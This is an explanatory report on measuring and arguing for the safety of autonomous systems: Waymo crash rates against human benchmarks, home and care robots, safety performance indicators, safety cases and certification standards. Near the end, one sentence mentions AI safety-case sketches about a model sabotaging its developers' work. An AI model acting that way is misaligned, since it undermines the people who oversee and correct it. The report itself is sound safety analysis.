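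The researchers judged subjectively whether each crash was reportable, but data on police involvement support their judgements. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes coded as not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. The analysis still relies on Waymo for the mileage.

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive and adjusts for unreported crashes, while the IIHS benchmark is an average over the whole urban area without that adjustment. Waymo's injury rate in the city is 90% lower in the first comparison and 76% lower in the second. Both comparisons clearly favour Waymo, but the exact percentage is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

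### Empty cars

A Waymo between trips has no occupants who could be injured, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of the driverless Waymos in the reportable crashes they studied were empty, and they call this a statistical bias in the injury comparison.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured how empty cars affect injury rates across all US driverless car operators. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The rate was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

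A rough correction is to assume that every Waymo car was occupied and raise the number of injury crashes in proportion, from 183 to about 285. That is still 72% below the human benchmark. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes are 82% below the benchmark. Empty cars also benefit the public by putting fewer people at risk, unless they add a lot of traffic.

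Jang's study is also useful because it compares types of crash and needs no mileage, so it can include companies that publish none. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, although the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. This is some evidence against the explanation that the ratio is low because driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit more often.

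### Which human drivers?

The average human driving record includes drivers who were drunk, texting or half asleep. Koopman (2024), in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that alcohol or other impairment plays a part in 28% of US road deaths, and that 60-year-old drivers are about 3.5 times safer than 16-year-olds. New cars also have safety features that the average car, about 12 years old, may lack.

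A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and still had 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). There is no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

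Professional drivers are another possible standard. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. The comparison used 3 Waymo crashes in 220 million miles and 16 taxi and ride-hailing crashes in 1.75 billion miles, according to an opinion article in City Journal. With one fewer Waymo crash, the two rates would have been almost equal. In one of the three Waymo crashes, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo (Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*).

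City Journal also argued that the New York figures counted only critical injuries, a much narrower category than serious ones. The researchers have since retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. The current version, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, calls Waymo's record encouraging but still recommends a comparison with professional drivers before the city licenses robotaxis. This is reasonable, but cities would need to publish consistent crash and mileage data for those drivers.

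### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference from human drivers. The human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, people driving Waymo's 50 million miles would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo had none, which is almost no evidence that it has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers.

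The longer record is a little more informative. City Journal reports two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 220 million driverless miles. In one, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from behind. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a different vehicle then struck him. It is fair to include both, since the human figure also includes blameless drivers. Human drivers would average 4.9 fatal crashes over that distance, but would have two or fewer about 14% of the time by chance. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the record is not yet strong evidence that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

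Another death followed in August, when a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026)).

Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure was for a record with no deaths. Philip Koopman said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need a billion miles. The arithmetic supports that estimate. Human drivers would have about 22 fatal crashes over a billion miles, and if Waymo were only as safe as they are, it would have less than a 1% chance of having 11 or fewer. Waymo drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would reach a billion around 2030, and sooner if its fleet grows as planned.

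IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that no other US company publishes the mileage needed to judge its driverless cars this way. Without mileage figures, nobody can tell whether a rise in crashes means worse driving or just more cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of self-driving incidents rose slightly over time while the rate per mile fell, although neither trend was statistically significant.

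### The missing hours at home and at school

Home robots have no equivalent of Waymo's mileage. Makers don't publish hours of use, and total hours would not be enough, because an hour folding laundry in an empty house would count the same as an hour helping someone into a bath. A useful record would show how often the robot helped someone bathe, climbed stairs, carried a hot pan or had a child within reach.

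Hospital injury reports could show how many people a type of robot has hurt, if staff recorded the robot's part in each accident. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how much the robots are used, because 20 injuries could mean that the robot is dangerous or only that many people use it.

There is also no agreed human baseline to compare a system against. A robot that bathes an older woman might replace a trained carer or a tired daughter, or the woman might otherwise bathe alone or not at all. These alternatives carry different risks, and nobody records how many hours families spend helping relatives wash, which makes the risk of family care hard to estimate. A maker could make almost any robot look safe by comparing it with the most dangerous alternative.

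Talking toys have the same gap, and people also disagree about what counts as harm. A manufacturer could publish the number of conversations and the share in which the toy helped a child find matches.

School monitoring tools produce plenty of false alarms to count, but their misses are harder to measure. Suppose a gun-detection system runs on thousands of cameras for a year and misses no guns. In the rule of three, *n* is the number of guns carried past the cameras, not the number of hours the cameras ran. If there were only two guns, detecting both is almost no evidence that the system would detect a third. The district could have staff carry replica guns past the cameras when the buildings are empty, but a replica in an empty corridor is easier to spot than a real gun in a crowd.

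### What workplace records offer

Workplaces are better placed because employers already record both injuries and hours worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates an injury rate as

injuries × 200,000 / hours worked,

where 200,000 hours is a year's work for 100 full-time employees. In 2023 the rate for private industry was 2.4, which is 12 injuries per million hours.

That baseline is high enough for one large site to provide useful evidence within a year. At the average rate, a warehouse with 500 full-time workers, who together work a million hours a year, would have about 12 injuries. If it brought in mobile robots and recorded only six injuries the next year, there would be about a 5% chance of a count that low even if the underlying injury rate had not changed. The manager would also have to check that nothing else had changed, such as the staff or the workload.

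Deaths are far too rare for this. At the 2023 rate of 3.5 per 100,000 full-time workers, the warehouse would average one every 57 years. National records can help show how such accidents happen. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots that struck a worker while moving under their own power, often during maintenance. The records do not include the hours that people spent near robots, so they cannot be used to calculate a death rate. Most of the cases also involved older machines than today's mobile robots.

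An overall injury rate can also hide a new danger. If the robots do the heavy lifting, back injuries may fall by eight while robots knock down three people who would otherwise have been unhurt. The site should record collisions separately, along with the hours that people and robots spend in the same aisle.

### Staged tests, simulation and near misses

A maker can stage rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose a child reaches into the tub during one in every 50 baths. A laboratory could put a child-sized dummy beside the tub in every test, and 1,000 clean tests would show that the robot mishandles that situation less than 3 times in 1,000. Since the situation arises in only one bath in 50, the robot would mishandle it in fewer than 3 of every 50,000 baths overall. Establishing the same limit by testing ordinary baths would take 50,000 of them.

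The shortcut depends on the one-in-50 figure, which has to come from observing real homes. It also sets no limit on the risk from hazards that nobody thought to stage.

Simulation makes tests even easier to repeat. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which the road record can't yet provide. But people had caused all of these crashes, so the sample could not include errors that only a computer would make, such as driving on with a pedestrian trapped underneath, as a Cruise robotaxi did in 2023. Some simulated household benchmarks have a further weakness, which is that nobody moves except the robot.

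Near misses happen in real use, and far more often than injuries. A home robot could log each time its monitor stopped it from running hot water while someone was in the tub. A rise in those events after an update would warn the maker before anyone got hurt.

Turning near misses into an injury rate is harder, because it requires knowing how many near misses occur for each injury. That ratio differs between people and machines. About one in 18 injury crashes is serious or fatal for human drivers in Waymo's benchmark, compared with about one in 60 for Waymo. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted ten serious or fatal crashes instead of three. For another machine, the human ratio could predict too few.

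In *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026), Koopman calls it a "big misunderstanding" that testing makes a system safe. A test can reveal a scalding risk, but someone still has to fit a valve to prevent scalding. Most makers will have to combine limited field data with staged tests and engineering analysis, usually in a safety case.

### When a good average is not enough

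Koopman also argues that a lower average risk is only a starting point. One main reason is that the risk may shift to people who did not agree to it. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 40 car occupants and 10 pedestrians a year, and robotaxis would kill 10 occupants and 15 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, but pedestrians would be in more danger. Waymo's figures are reassuring on this point because injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, though the figures do not separate out children or people in wheelchairs.

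Second, a machine can drive negligently and still have a good record. A driver who runs a red light gets a ticket no matter how many safe miles came before. Koopman applies this to the Cruise crash, in which another car first knocked a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. He argues that the robotaxi should have become more cautious when that collision was predictable, and should not have moved while she was underneath it. Similarly, having few injuries elsewhere does not make it acceptable for a Waymo to pass a stopped school bus.

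The reply is that delay also kills people. *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, from the association of US state highway safety offices (GHSA), quotes the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, as saying that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' crash record. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. About 36,640 Americans died on the roads last year, according to The New Republic. If driverless cars were 10% safer than human drivers and did a tenth of the driving, they would save roughly 370 lives a year.

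The argument for deploying early is sound if the cars really are safer, but a company with few miles cannot yet show that. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an objection that a drug company can't escape the rules on trials by pointing out that cancer patients would have died anyway. Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, likewise prefers a "do no harm" policy to accepting danger now for a benefit later. Deploying too soon can also cause delays. Teoh and colleagues point out that Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes were each shut down by a single notorious crash.

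The evidence on injuries from Waymo's cars is now strong enough that keeping them off streets like those they already serve probably does more harm than good. Human drivers would have only about four fatal crashes a year over the distance that Waymo currently drives, so the immediate stakes are small, but they grow with the fleet. A regulator can still demand a fix to how the cars behave around school buses while they keep running.

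Suppose the staff of a care home scald ten residents a year in the bath, including one with numb feet, and robots would scald four, all with numb feet. The robots' maker could truthfully advertise 60% fewer scalds, although the risk to the residents least able to feel the heat would quadruple. Those residents need their own safety target. To show that robots scald them less than once per 10,000 baths, the maker would need 30,000 test baths under their conditions without a scald, not counting baths for other residents.

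## Safety cases: the written argument for a particular use

A safety case lets a maker argue that a system is safe from smaller tests, measurements and engineering analysis, since no maker can run 30,000 test baths for every task and every group of users. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and carmakers and hospitals have since adopted it.

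The usual definition of a safety case comes from a British defence standard, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a stated use and setting. A safety case can therefore show only that a robot is safe for one job in one kind of place.

### Claims, context, evidence and doubts

A safety case is structured as a tree, which engineers often draw in Goal Structuring Notation. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts. The main claim is at the top, along with the context in which it is meant to hold. The writers of the case split this claim into sub-claims and explain why the sub-claims are enough to establish it. They keep splitting until a test or measurement can support each claim directly. A good case also lists its defeaters, the observations that would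 show a claim to be false or its evidence to be worthless.

A safety case requires the maker to explain which claim a brake test supports, and why a test on a dry laboratory floor is evidence of how the brakes will work on a wet kitchen floor, whereas a checklist only requires an inspector to confirm that the brakes were tested. Checklists work well for familiar machines because the people who write them know from past accidents what to include, but nobody has that experience with home humanoids.

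A safety case can fail because its evidence is weak, because its sub-claims don't cover everything the main claim requires, or because an assumption stops being true once the product is in use. The following example has all three problems.

### A robot that carries hot drinks

Suppose a wheeled robot takes tea and coffee from a care home's kitchen to its 40 residents. The figures here are invented. The main claim is that the robot causes a scald needing medical treatment in fewer than 1 of every 100,000 deliveries. The claim is meant to hold in this context:

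- The floors are level, and the robot uses no stairs.
- A locked machine fills every mug, and every mug has a screw-on lid with a small spout.
- All the residents are adults, and carers are on duty whenever the robot serves.
- The carers keep a list of residents who can't hold a hot mug safely.
- The robot runs the software version that the maker tested.

At 60 drinks a day, the robot makes 21,900 deliveries a year, so the claim allows one scald about every four and a half years. By the 3/*n* rule, testing the claim directly would take 300,000 deliveries without a scald, or nearly 14 years in this home. Splitting it into a separate claim for each stage of a delivery can avoid that wait.

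| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | An observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Filling: every drink leaves the kitchen at 60 °C or below with its lid locked | Calibration records for the drinks machine, and tests of the sensor that detects a loose lid | A carer tops up a lukewarm mug from the kettle |
| Carrying: the robot spills a drink in fewer than 1 of 500,000 deliveries | A count of how often people knock the robot, and bench tests of the lids | A lid leaks after 200 trips through the dishwasher, and the bench tests used new lids |
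| Handing over: someone who can't hold a mug safely gets one in fewer than 1 of 200,000 deliveries | Staged attempts to take the wrong mug, and checks that carers update the list | A resident's hands become shaky overnight, and the robot uses yesterday's list |

The temperature limit makes a spill less serious but does not remove the hazard. People like to drink coffee at close to sixty degrees, but liquid that hot can burn an adult deeply in about five seconds, and thin skin burns faster. The other two sub-claims must therefore establish that spills are rare.

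For carrying, the maker first runs a trial with cold water and finds that something knocks the robot hard in 1 of 500 deliveries. On a bench, a machine then knocks 3,000 full mugs and none leaks, so a lid leaks in fewer than 1 of 1,000 knocks. Together these give

(1/500) × (1/1,000) = 1/500,000.

For handing over, carers find that a resident on the list reaches for a mug in 1 of 200 deliveries. In 3,000 staged attempts, the robot keeps hold of the mug every time, so it fails in fewer than 1 of 1,000. That gives

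(1/200) × (1/1,000) = 1/200,000.

Even if every spill and every wrong handover scalded someone, there would be 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 scalds per 100,000 deliveries. The remaining 0.3 is a margin for a faulty drinks machine and hazards nobody listed.

One obvious gap is that the argument stops when the resident takes the mug. She may fall asleep ten minutes later and tip it into her lap. The writers could add a sub-claim about what happens after delivery, or they could narrow the main claim to the delivery itself. Narrowing the claim takes less work, and it is honest as long as the home's managers know that they have to deal with the remaining risk themselves.

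### The same robot in a family home

If a family with a toddler and a dog buys the same robot, with identical hardware and software, much of the evidence no longer supports the claim.

| Evidence from the care home | Does it apply in the family home? |
|---|---|
| The drinks machine never exceeds 60 °C | No. The family uses a kettle |
| 3,000 bench knocks without a leak | Yes, if the family uses the same mugs and replaces worn lids |
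| One hard knock in 500 deliveries | No. Someone has to count again in homes with children and pets |
| The robot brakes without spilling on level floors | Only after new tests on rugs and door sills |
| 3,000 staged handovers | No. They involved adults and a list that carers kept |
| The carers' list | No. Nobody keeps one |

The number of knocks depends on the household and not on the robot's engineering. If the toddler and the dog knock the robot in 1 of 20 deliveries, the bench tests can rule out only spill rates above

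(1/20) × (1/1,000) = 1/20,000,

which is five times what the main claim allows for all causes together. The drink may also be near boiling, and a toddler's skin burns faster than an adult's.

The maker could fix part of the argument by designing the mug to stay locked until the drink has cooled to 50 °C. It could then rely less on evidence about the family's habits, which it can't control, and more on laboratory tests of the mug.

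### What UL 4600 demands

UL 4600, published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author, is the best-known standard for judging safety cases for autonomous products. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, gives examples of questions that a driverless truck's safety case should address, such as what happens if mud covers a sensor. A safety case for a whole fleet has to address thousands of such questions.

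The standard sets criteria for assessing a safety case and does not prescribe how to design the product. For instance, the maker must keep a hazard log, but ANSI notes that any reasonable way of finding the hazards is acceptable. Ratiu and colleagues explain that each clause comes with "prompt elements", points for the safety case's writers to consider, which range from mandatory to recommended and also include pitfalls. Some are quite specific. In the version put to a vote before publication, a claim that a vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough needed at least two figures, how often it misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there (*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021)). Both would matter for the drinks robot, which could hit a resident it fails to detect or spill the tea by braking hard for one who isn't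 there.

According to UL's summary, UL 4600 does not set an acceptable level of risk or a pass mark. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that, under the standard's definitions, a product is "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it, so whoever writes the case decides what "safe" means. The drinks robot's maker could claim fewer than one scald in 10,000 deliveries, which would allow one every five and a half months in this home, and still write a well-formed case. But the maker would have to state that number in the case, and a care home could reject it.

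According to GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the standard's scope describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". The standard's prompts also reflect its origins in vehicles, so a maker of home robots would have to identify hazards such as worn lids and sleepy residents with little help from them.

To conform, a company audits itself and has an independent assessor examine the safety case. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the assessor may be an employee of the company. An employee knows the product well and can see confidential data, but may find it hard to tell a manager that the launch has to wait. A care home or a regulator would have good reason to want an outside assessor.

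### Testing the argument after release

UL 4600 also requires makers to keep checking the argument with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. For the drinks robot, one indicator could be the number of hard knocks per 500 deliveries. If that number rises well above one, the evidence no longer supports the claim about carrying, even if nobody has been hurt.

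In the family home, this indicator would reveal the problem quickly. At ten drinks a day, the robot would record about seven hard knocks in its first two weeks, compared with one every 50 days at the care-home rate.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as scalds. Leading indicators give earlier warning, such as the number of lids that fail a nightly leak check. UL 4600 does not allow makers to rely on lagging indicators alone. A driverless taxi company should count every time one of its cars passes a school bus that has its stop arms out. It could also track how often remote agents give wrong answers to recorded test questions, since that rate might rise before any car passes a bus.

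When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company has to find the cause and respond. Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, list responses that range from driving more slowly to grounding the whole fleet. They also note that a claim can be false while its indicator looks normal, and that a warning may come too late to act on. They therefore propose counting the cases in which someone was hurt even though none of the more detailed indicators had crossed a threshold. One such case would be a resident who fell asleep with her mug and was scalded, which would show that the indicators had left out a whole stage of the drink's journey.

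Some evidence suggests that such measurements are informative. In a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarised in October 2026, the European Commission tested possible indicators on US recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But recognising a crash as it develops is easier than warning a company weeks ahead that its fleet is becoming less safe.

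### The part that learned from data

The drinks robot detects people with a learned model, and an engineer can't confirm its reliability by reading the code. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for this part of a safety case. They developed it at the University of York, and it has six stages, each of which produces a piece of the argument. For the robot's person detector, they could go as follows:

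1. **Scope.** The engineers work out what the whole robot needs from the detector. It has to find anyone in the robot's path early enough for the robot to stop without spilling.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this need into something measurable, such as detecting 999 of every 1,000 people at a distance of three metres, including people who are lying on the floor.
3. **Data.** They specify what the training pictures must include, such as wheelchairs, walking frames and dim corridors, and check that the pictures meet the specification.
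4. **Training.** They train the model and record why they chose this design over others.
5. **Verification.** A separate team tests the model on pictures that its developers have never had.
6. **Deployment.** They test the detector inside the real robot and decide how the robot should respond when it gets something wrong.

A problem with the move to a family home would first show up at the data stage. If the specification omitted crawling toddlers, the detector's excellent test results don't measure how well it detects them.

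York's researchers have also written broader guidance, called SACE, which covers the whole system and its surroundings in eight stages. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as a level above AMLAS. If the robot's brakes are too weak, even a perfect detector is little use, and only an argument about the whole robot would reveal the problem.

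ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, covers similar topics for road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI, data collection, training, testing and monitoring on the road, and it requires an argument that the result is safe enough. It extends the car industry's existing standards on hazards caused by malfunctions (ISO 26262) and hazards that arise without one (ISO 21448). A robot maker could use its methods, but it was not written for homes. It is also a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members.

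Both methods are easiest to apply when the learned part has a single, well-defined job. But developers are moving towards end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the movement. Japan told a UN working group in October 2026 that people have little insight into how such systems reach decisions, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. An end-to-end system may also have no separate person detector to test, in which case the safety case has to rely more on tests of the whole machine and on independent monitors.

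### Bias, paperwork and secrecy

People whose job is to argue that a machine is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, raised this objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Whoever writes the drinks robot's case has more reason to run another 3,000 bench tests with new lids than to test a lid that has been washed 200 times.

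The worst known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official *Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it should have identified the danger. Everyone who handled the document had treated it as a formality. The people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for decades, and they left about 40% of the hazards open.

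Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them short and easy to understand, and renaming them "risk cases", so that their authors would look for danger. Another remedy is to have a separate team try to defeat each claim. The authors then have to answer each objection, called a defeater, or admit that it stands. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to describe and manage defeaters, and some of the research it draws on uses AI to generate them. That seems a better use of AI than writing the argument, because an engineer can quickly discard a silly objection but may miss the flaw in a fluent argument.

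A company can also state its criteria for release before it has the test results. Koopman recommends this to build public trust, which he says companies damage when they redact or withhold information. It limits bias as well, because nobody can move the threshold to fit a disappointing result.

Secrecy is harder to fix because safety cases contain trade secrets, and a full description of a robot's weak points would help an attacker. But if no outsider reads the case, only the company checks its argument. Consumer Reports (2026) warned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, that without independent evaluation a safety case could become "a documentation exercise". It asked for an assessment by the agency or independent experts, and for reports of miles driven as well as crashes.

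There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and serious oil and gas leaks later declined. But other rules, equipment and management practices changed in the same period, so safety cases may account for only part of the decline. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for their NASA report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). They listed seven claimed benefits, with evidence for and against each, but practitioners' experience can't replace a comparison with similar projects that didn't use safety cases. The best argument for safety cases is the more modest one that writing assumptions down makes them easier to challenge.

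### Who uses them

Safety cases are most developed for driverless vehicles. California finalised rules on 28 April 2026 that require a safety case for a permit. According to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026), the safety case must address at least 14 safety areas, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles will evaluate its substance, with outside experts if necessary. The rules don't define the "unreasonable risk" that would disqualify a vehicle.

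Companies must also complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can deploy ordinary-sized vehicles commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Even with no injury crashes, 100,000 miles would rule out only injury-crash rates above 30 per million miles, about eight times the human rate in the areas Waymo serves, so the safety case has to provide most of the assurance.

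The United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted its first global regulations for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, based on a safety case and an audited safety management system (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). The systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). During drafting, Consumer Reports objected that this comparison means little until someone specifies how to measure it.

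One of the two texts, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It is not yet in force. Those countries have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes its requirement that simulation, track and road tests together cover the foreseeable conditions, including those at the edge of the operational design domain. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring this coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence, since road tests are one of the three required kinds. But the requirement is sound, because a million miles of easy driving can leave out a junction that matters for safety.

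US federal law does not yet require safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February 2026, would require companies to write one and make it available to regulators. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected, in a report by Smart Cities Dive, that companies would not have to submit it routinely. Another bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require safety cases for driverless trucks. NHTSA may add a chapter on safety cases to its voluntary guidance.

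Gatik bases the safety case for its delivery trucks on UL 4600. Waymo (2025) had TÜV SÜD audit its safety case programme and its remote assistance. According to EVMagz, the auditors compared the programme with an industry guide to assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for structuring them. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo builds its case properly, but outsiders can't check the argument because Waymo has not published the full case. Uber's self-driving division put its "Safety Case Framework" in the public domain in 2019, the year after its test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. A framework lists the claims a company intends to support but does not include the evidence needed to support them.

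Developers of general AI models have also begun to adopt the method. Anthropic published three sketches of safety-case components in 2024. They concern dangers such as a model sabotaging its developers' work, so they would be little help to a robot maker that builds on a similar model and needs to show, for example, that its robot will notice a toddler.

No maker of home humanoids appears to have published a safety case, even in summary. A few pages would help buyers if they gave the main claim, the context, the kinds of evidence and any unanswered defeaters (reasons the argument might fail). A care-home manager could then point out facts the maker may have missed, such as that the lids go through the dishwasher every night, without needing to see the robot's software.

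## Certification before sale and the missing assessment of the site

Few people who buy a home robot will read a safety case. They are more likely to look for a certification mark on the box, as they would with a kettle, but the mark is much less informative for a robot.

### How a kettle reaches the shop

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements before sale. For an electric kettle, it goes roughly as follows:

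1. **Risk analysis.** The maker lists the ways the kettle could hurt someone, such as a shock from a wet base, a fire if it boils dry, or a scald if the lid drops off.
2. **Type test.** A laboratory takes a few kettles of that design and mistreats them. It boils them dry, spills water on the connector and disables parts to see what happens.
3. **Factory checks.** Workers test the insulation of each kettle. If an outside body certifies the kettle, its inspectors also visit to make sure that the factory still makes the design that passed.
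4. **Declaration or certificate.** In Europe, the maker signs a declaration and adds the CE mark itself. In the United States, kettles usually carry the mark of an independent laboratory, mainly because retailers expect one.

If the laboratory tests three kettles and all of them pass, the statistics alone rule out only failure rates above 63%. The test is still convincing because the factory makes every kettle alike. If the switch cuts the power at the right temperature in one kettle, it will almost certainly do so in the next.

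### Software in household controls

IEC 60730, the main standard for automatic controls in household appliances, sorts control functions into three classes. *IEC/UL 60730 Functional Safety*, a guide from the chipmaker Renesas, gives examples of each.

| Class | Role | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody relies on it for safety | Room thermostats, timers, lighting controls |
| B | Prevents the appliance from operating unsafely | Door lock and thermal cut-off on a washing machine |
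| C | Prevents special hazards | Burner control, thermal cut-off for sealed equipment |

An older edition of the general appliance standard, IEC (2001), requires Class C software wherever a software failure alone would create a hazard.

The testing company Intertek (2026) describes how it assesses the two stricter classes. Testers introduce faults deliberately to check the maker's analysis of what would happen. They expose the control to electromagnetic interference and confirm that its safety functions still work. They also review how the maker wrote and documented the software and managed changes to it.

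These checks are good at finding a faulty chip or a coding error, but a language model can choose 48 °C for a "toasty" bath without either fault. If a separate cut-off limits the water temperature, the model could reasonably count as Class A. If the maker relied on the model to notice a child in the tub, the model would need to meet Class B or C, and a review of its code would not show whether it can recognise a child.

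Intertek also notes that IEC 60730 does not explicitly require a risk assessment. That makes sense for a component such as a thermostat, because its maker may not know whether it will end up in a fridge or an oven. The appliance maker knows, and assesses the risk. The maker of a general-purpose robot similarly doesn't know what the owner will ask the robot to do, but there is no later manufacturer to assess the risk.

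### What UL 3300 covers

UL 3300 is an American and Canadian standard for robots that serve, inform, teach or entertain people. UL (2020) first issued it as an outline that covered movement in several directions, fire and electric shock, "external manipulation", the kinds of people who use the robot, and its surroundings. Staff of the US consumer safety agency took part in developing it. *CPSC Staff Meeting Log* (Dayal, 2021) describes a two-day meeting where a task group went through a list of robots and decided which to include.

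According to ULSE's *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025), UL 3300 is for robots used by or near ordinary consumers, in places such as restaurants, grocery stores and banks. UL's summary of the current edition, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), explains that the standard covers only the robotic function and supplements the standard for the product's ordinary function. For example, a robot vacuum would also have to meet the requirements for vacuum cleaners.

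This division works when the robot is a familiar product that moves by itself. A humanoid that fries eggs and helps someone into the bath has no single ordinary function, so it is unclear which other standards should apply. None of the topics in UL's 2020 outline concerns what a robot says, so a certified robot could still give a child dangerous advice.

Certification to the standard is now available, though it remains voluntary for home robots. PolicyRisk's *UL LLC Levels Up* (2025) reports that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recognised UL's laboratory as a certifier from 31 December 2025. I-Connect007 describes a new UL Solutions laboratory in South Korea that tests to the standard.

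### What a test on a sample assumes

A type test assumes that the units are identical, that the product does a fixed job, and that the maker can foresee how people will use it. These assumptions all hold well enough for a kettle.

| Assumption | General-purpose home robot | Voice assistant | Toy that calls a remote model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical units | Holds for the hardware. Behaviour can differ as each robot maps and remembers its home | Holds for the hardware. Each owner links different devices | Holds for the hardware. The model can change without the toy changing |
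| Fixed function | Fails: it attempts whatever someone asks | Holds for timers and alarms, fails for open questions | Fails: it talks about anything |
| Foreseeable use | Holds in part: makers can foresee many accidents but not every combination | Holds in part: children will ask for games, but the answers vary | Holds in part: a child may ask for matches, but conversations take unpredictable turns |

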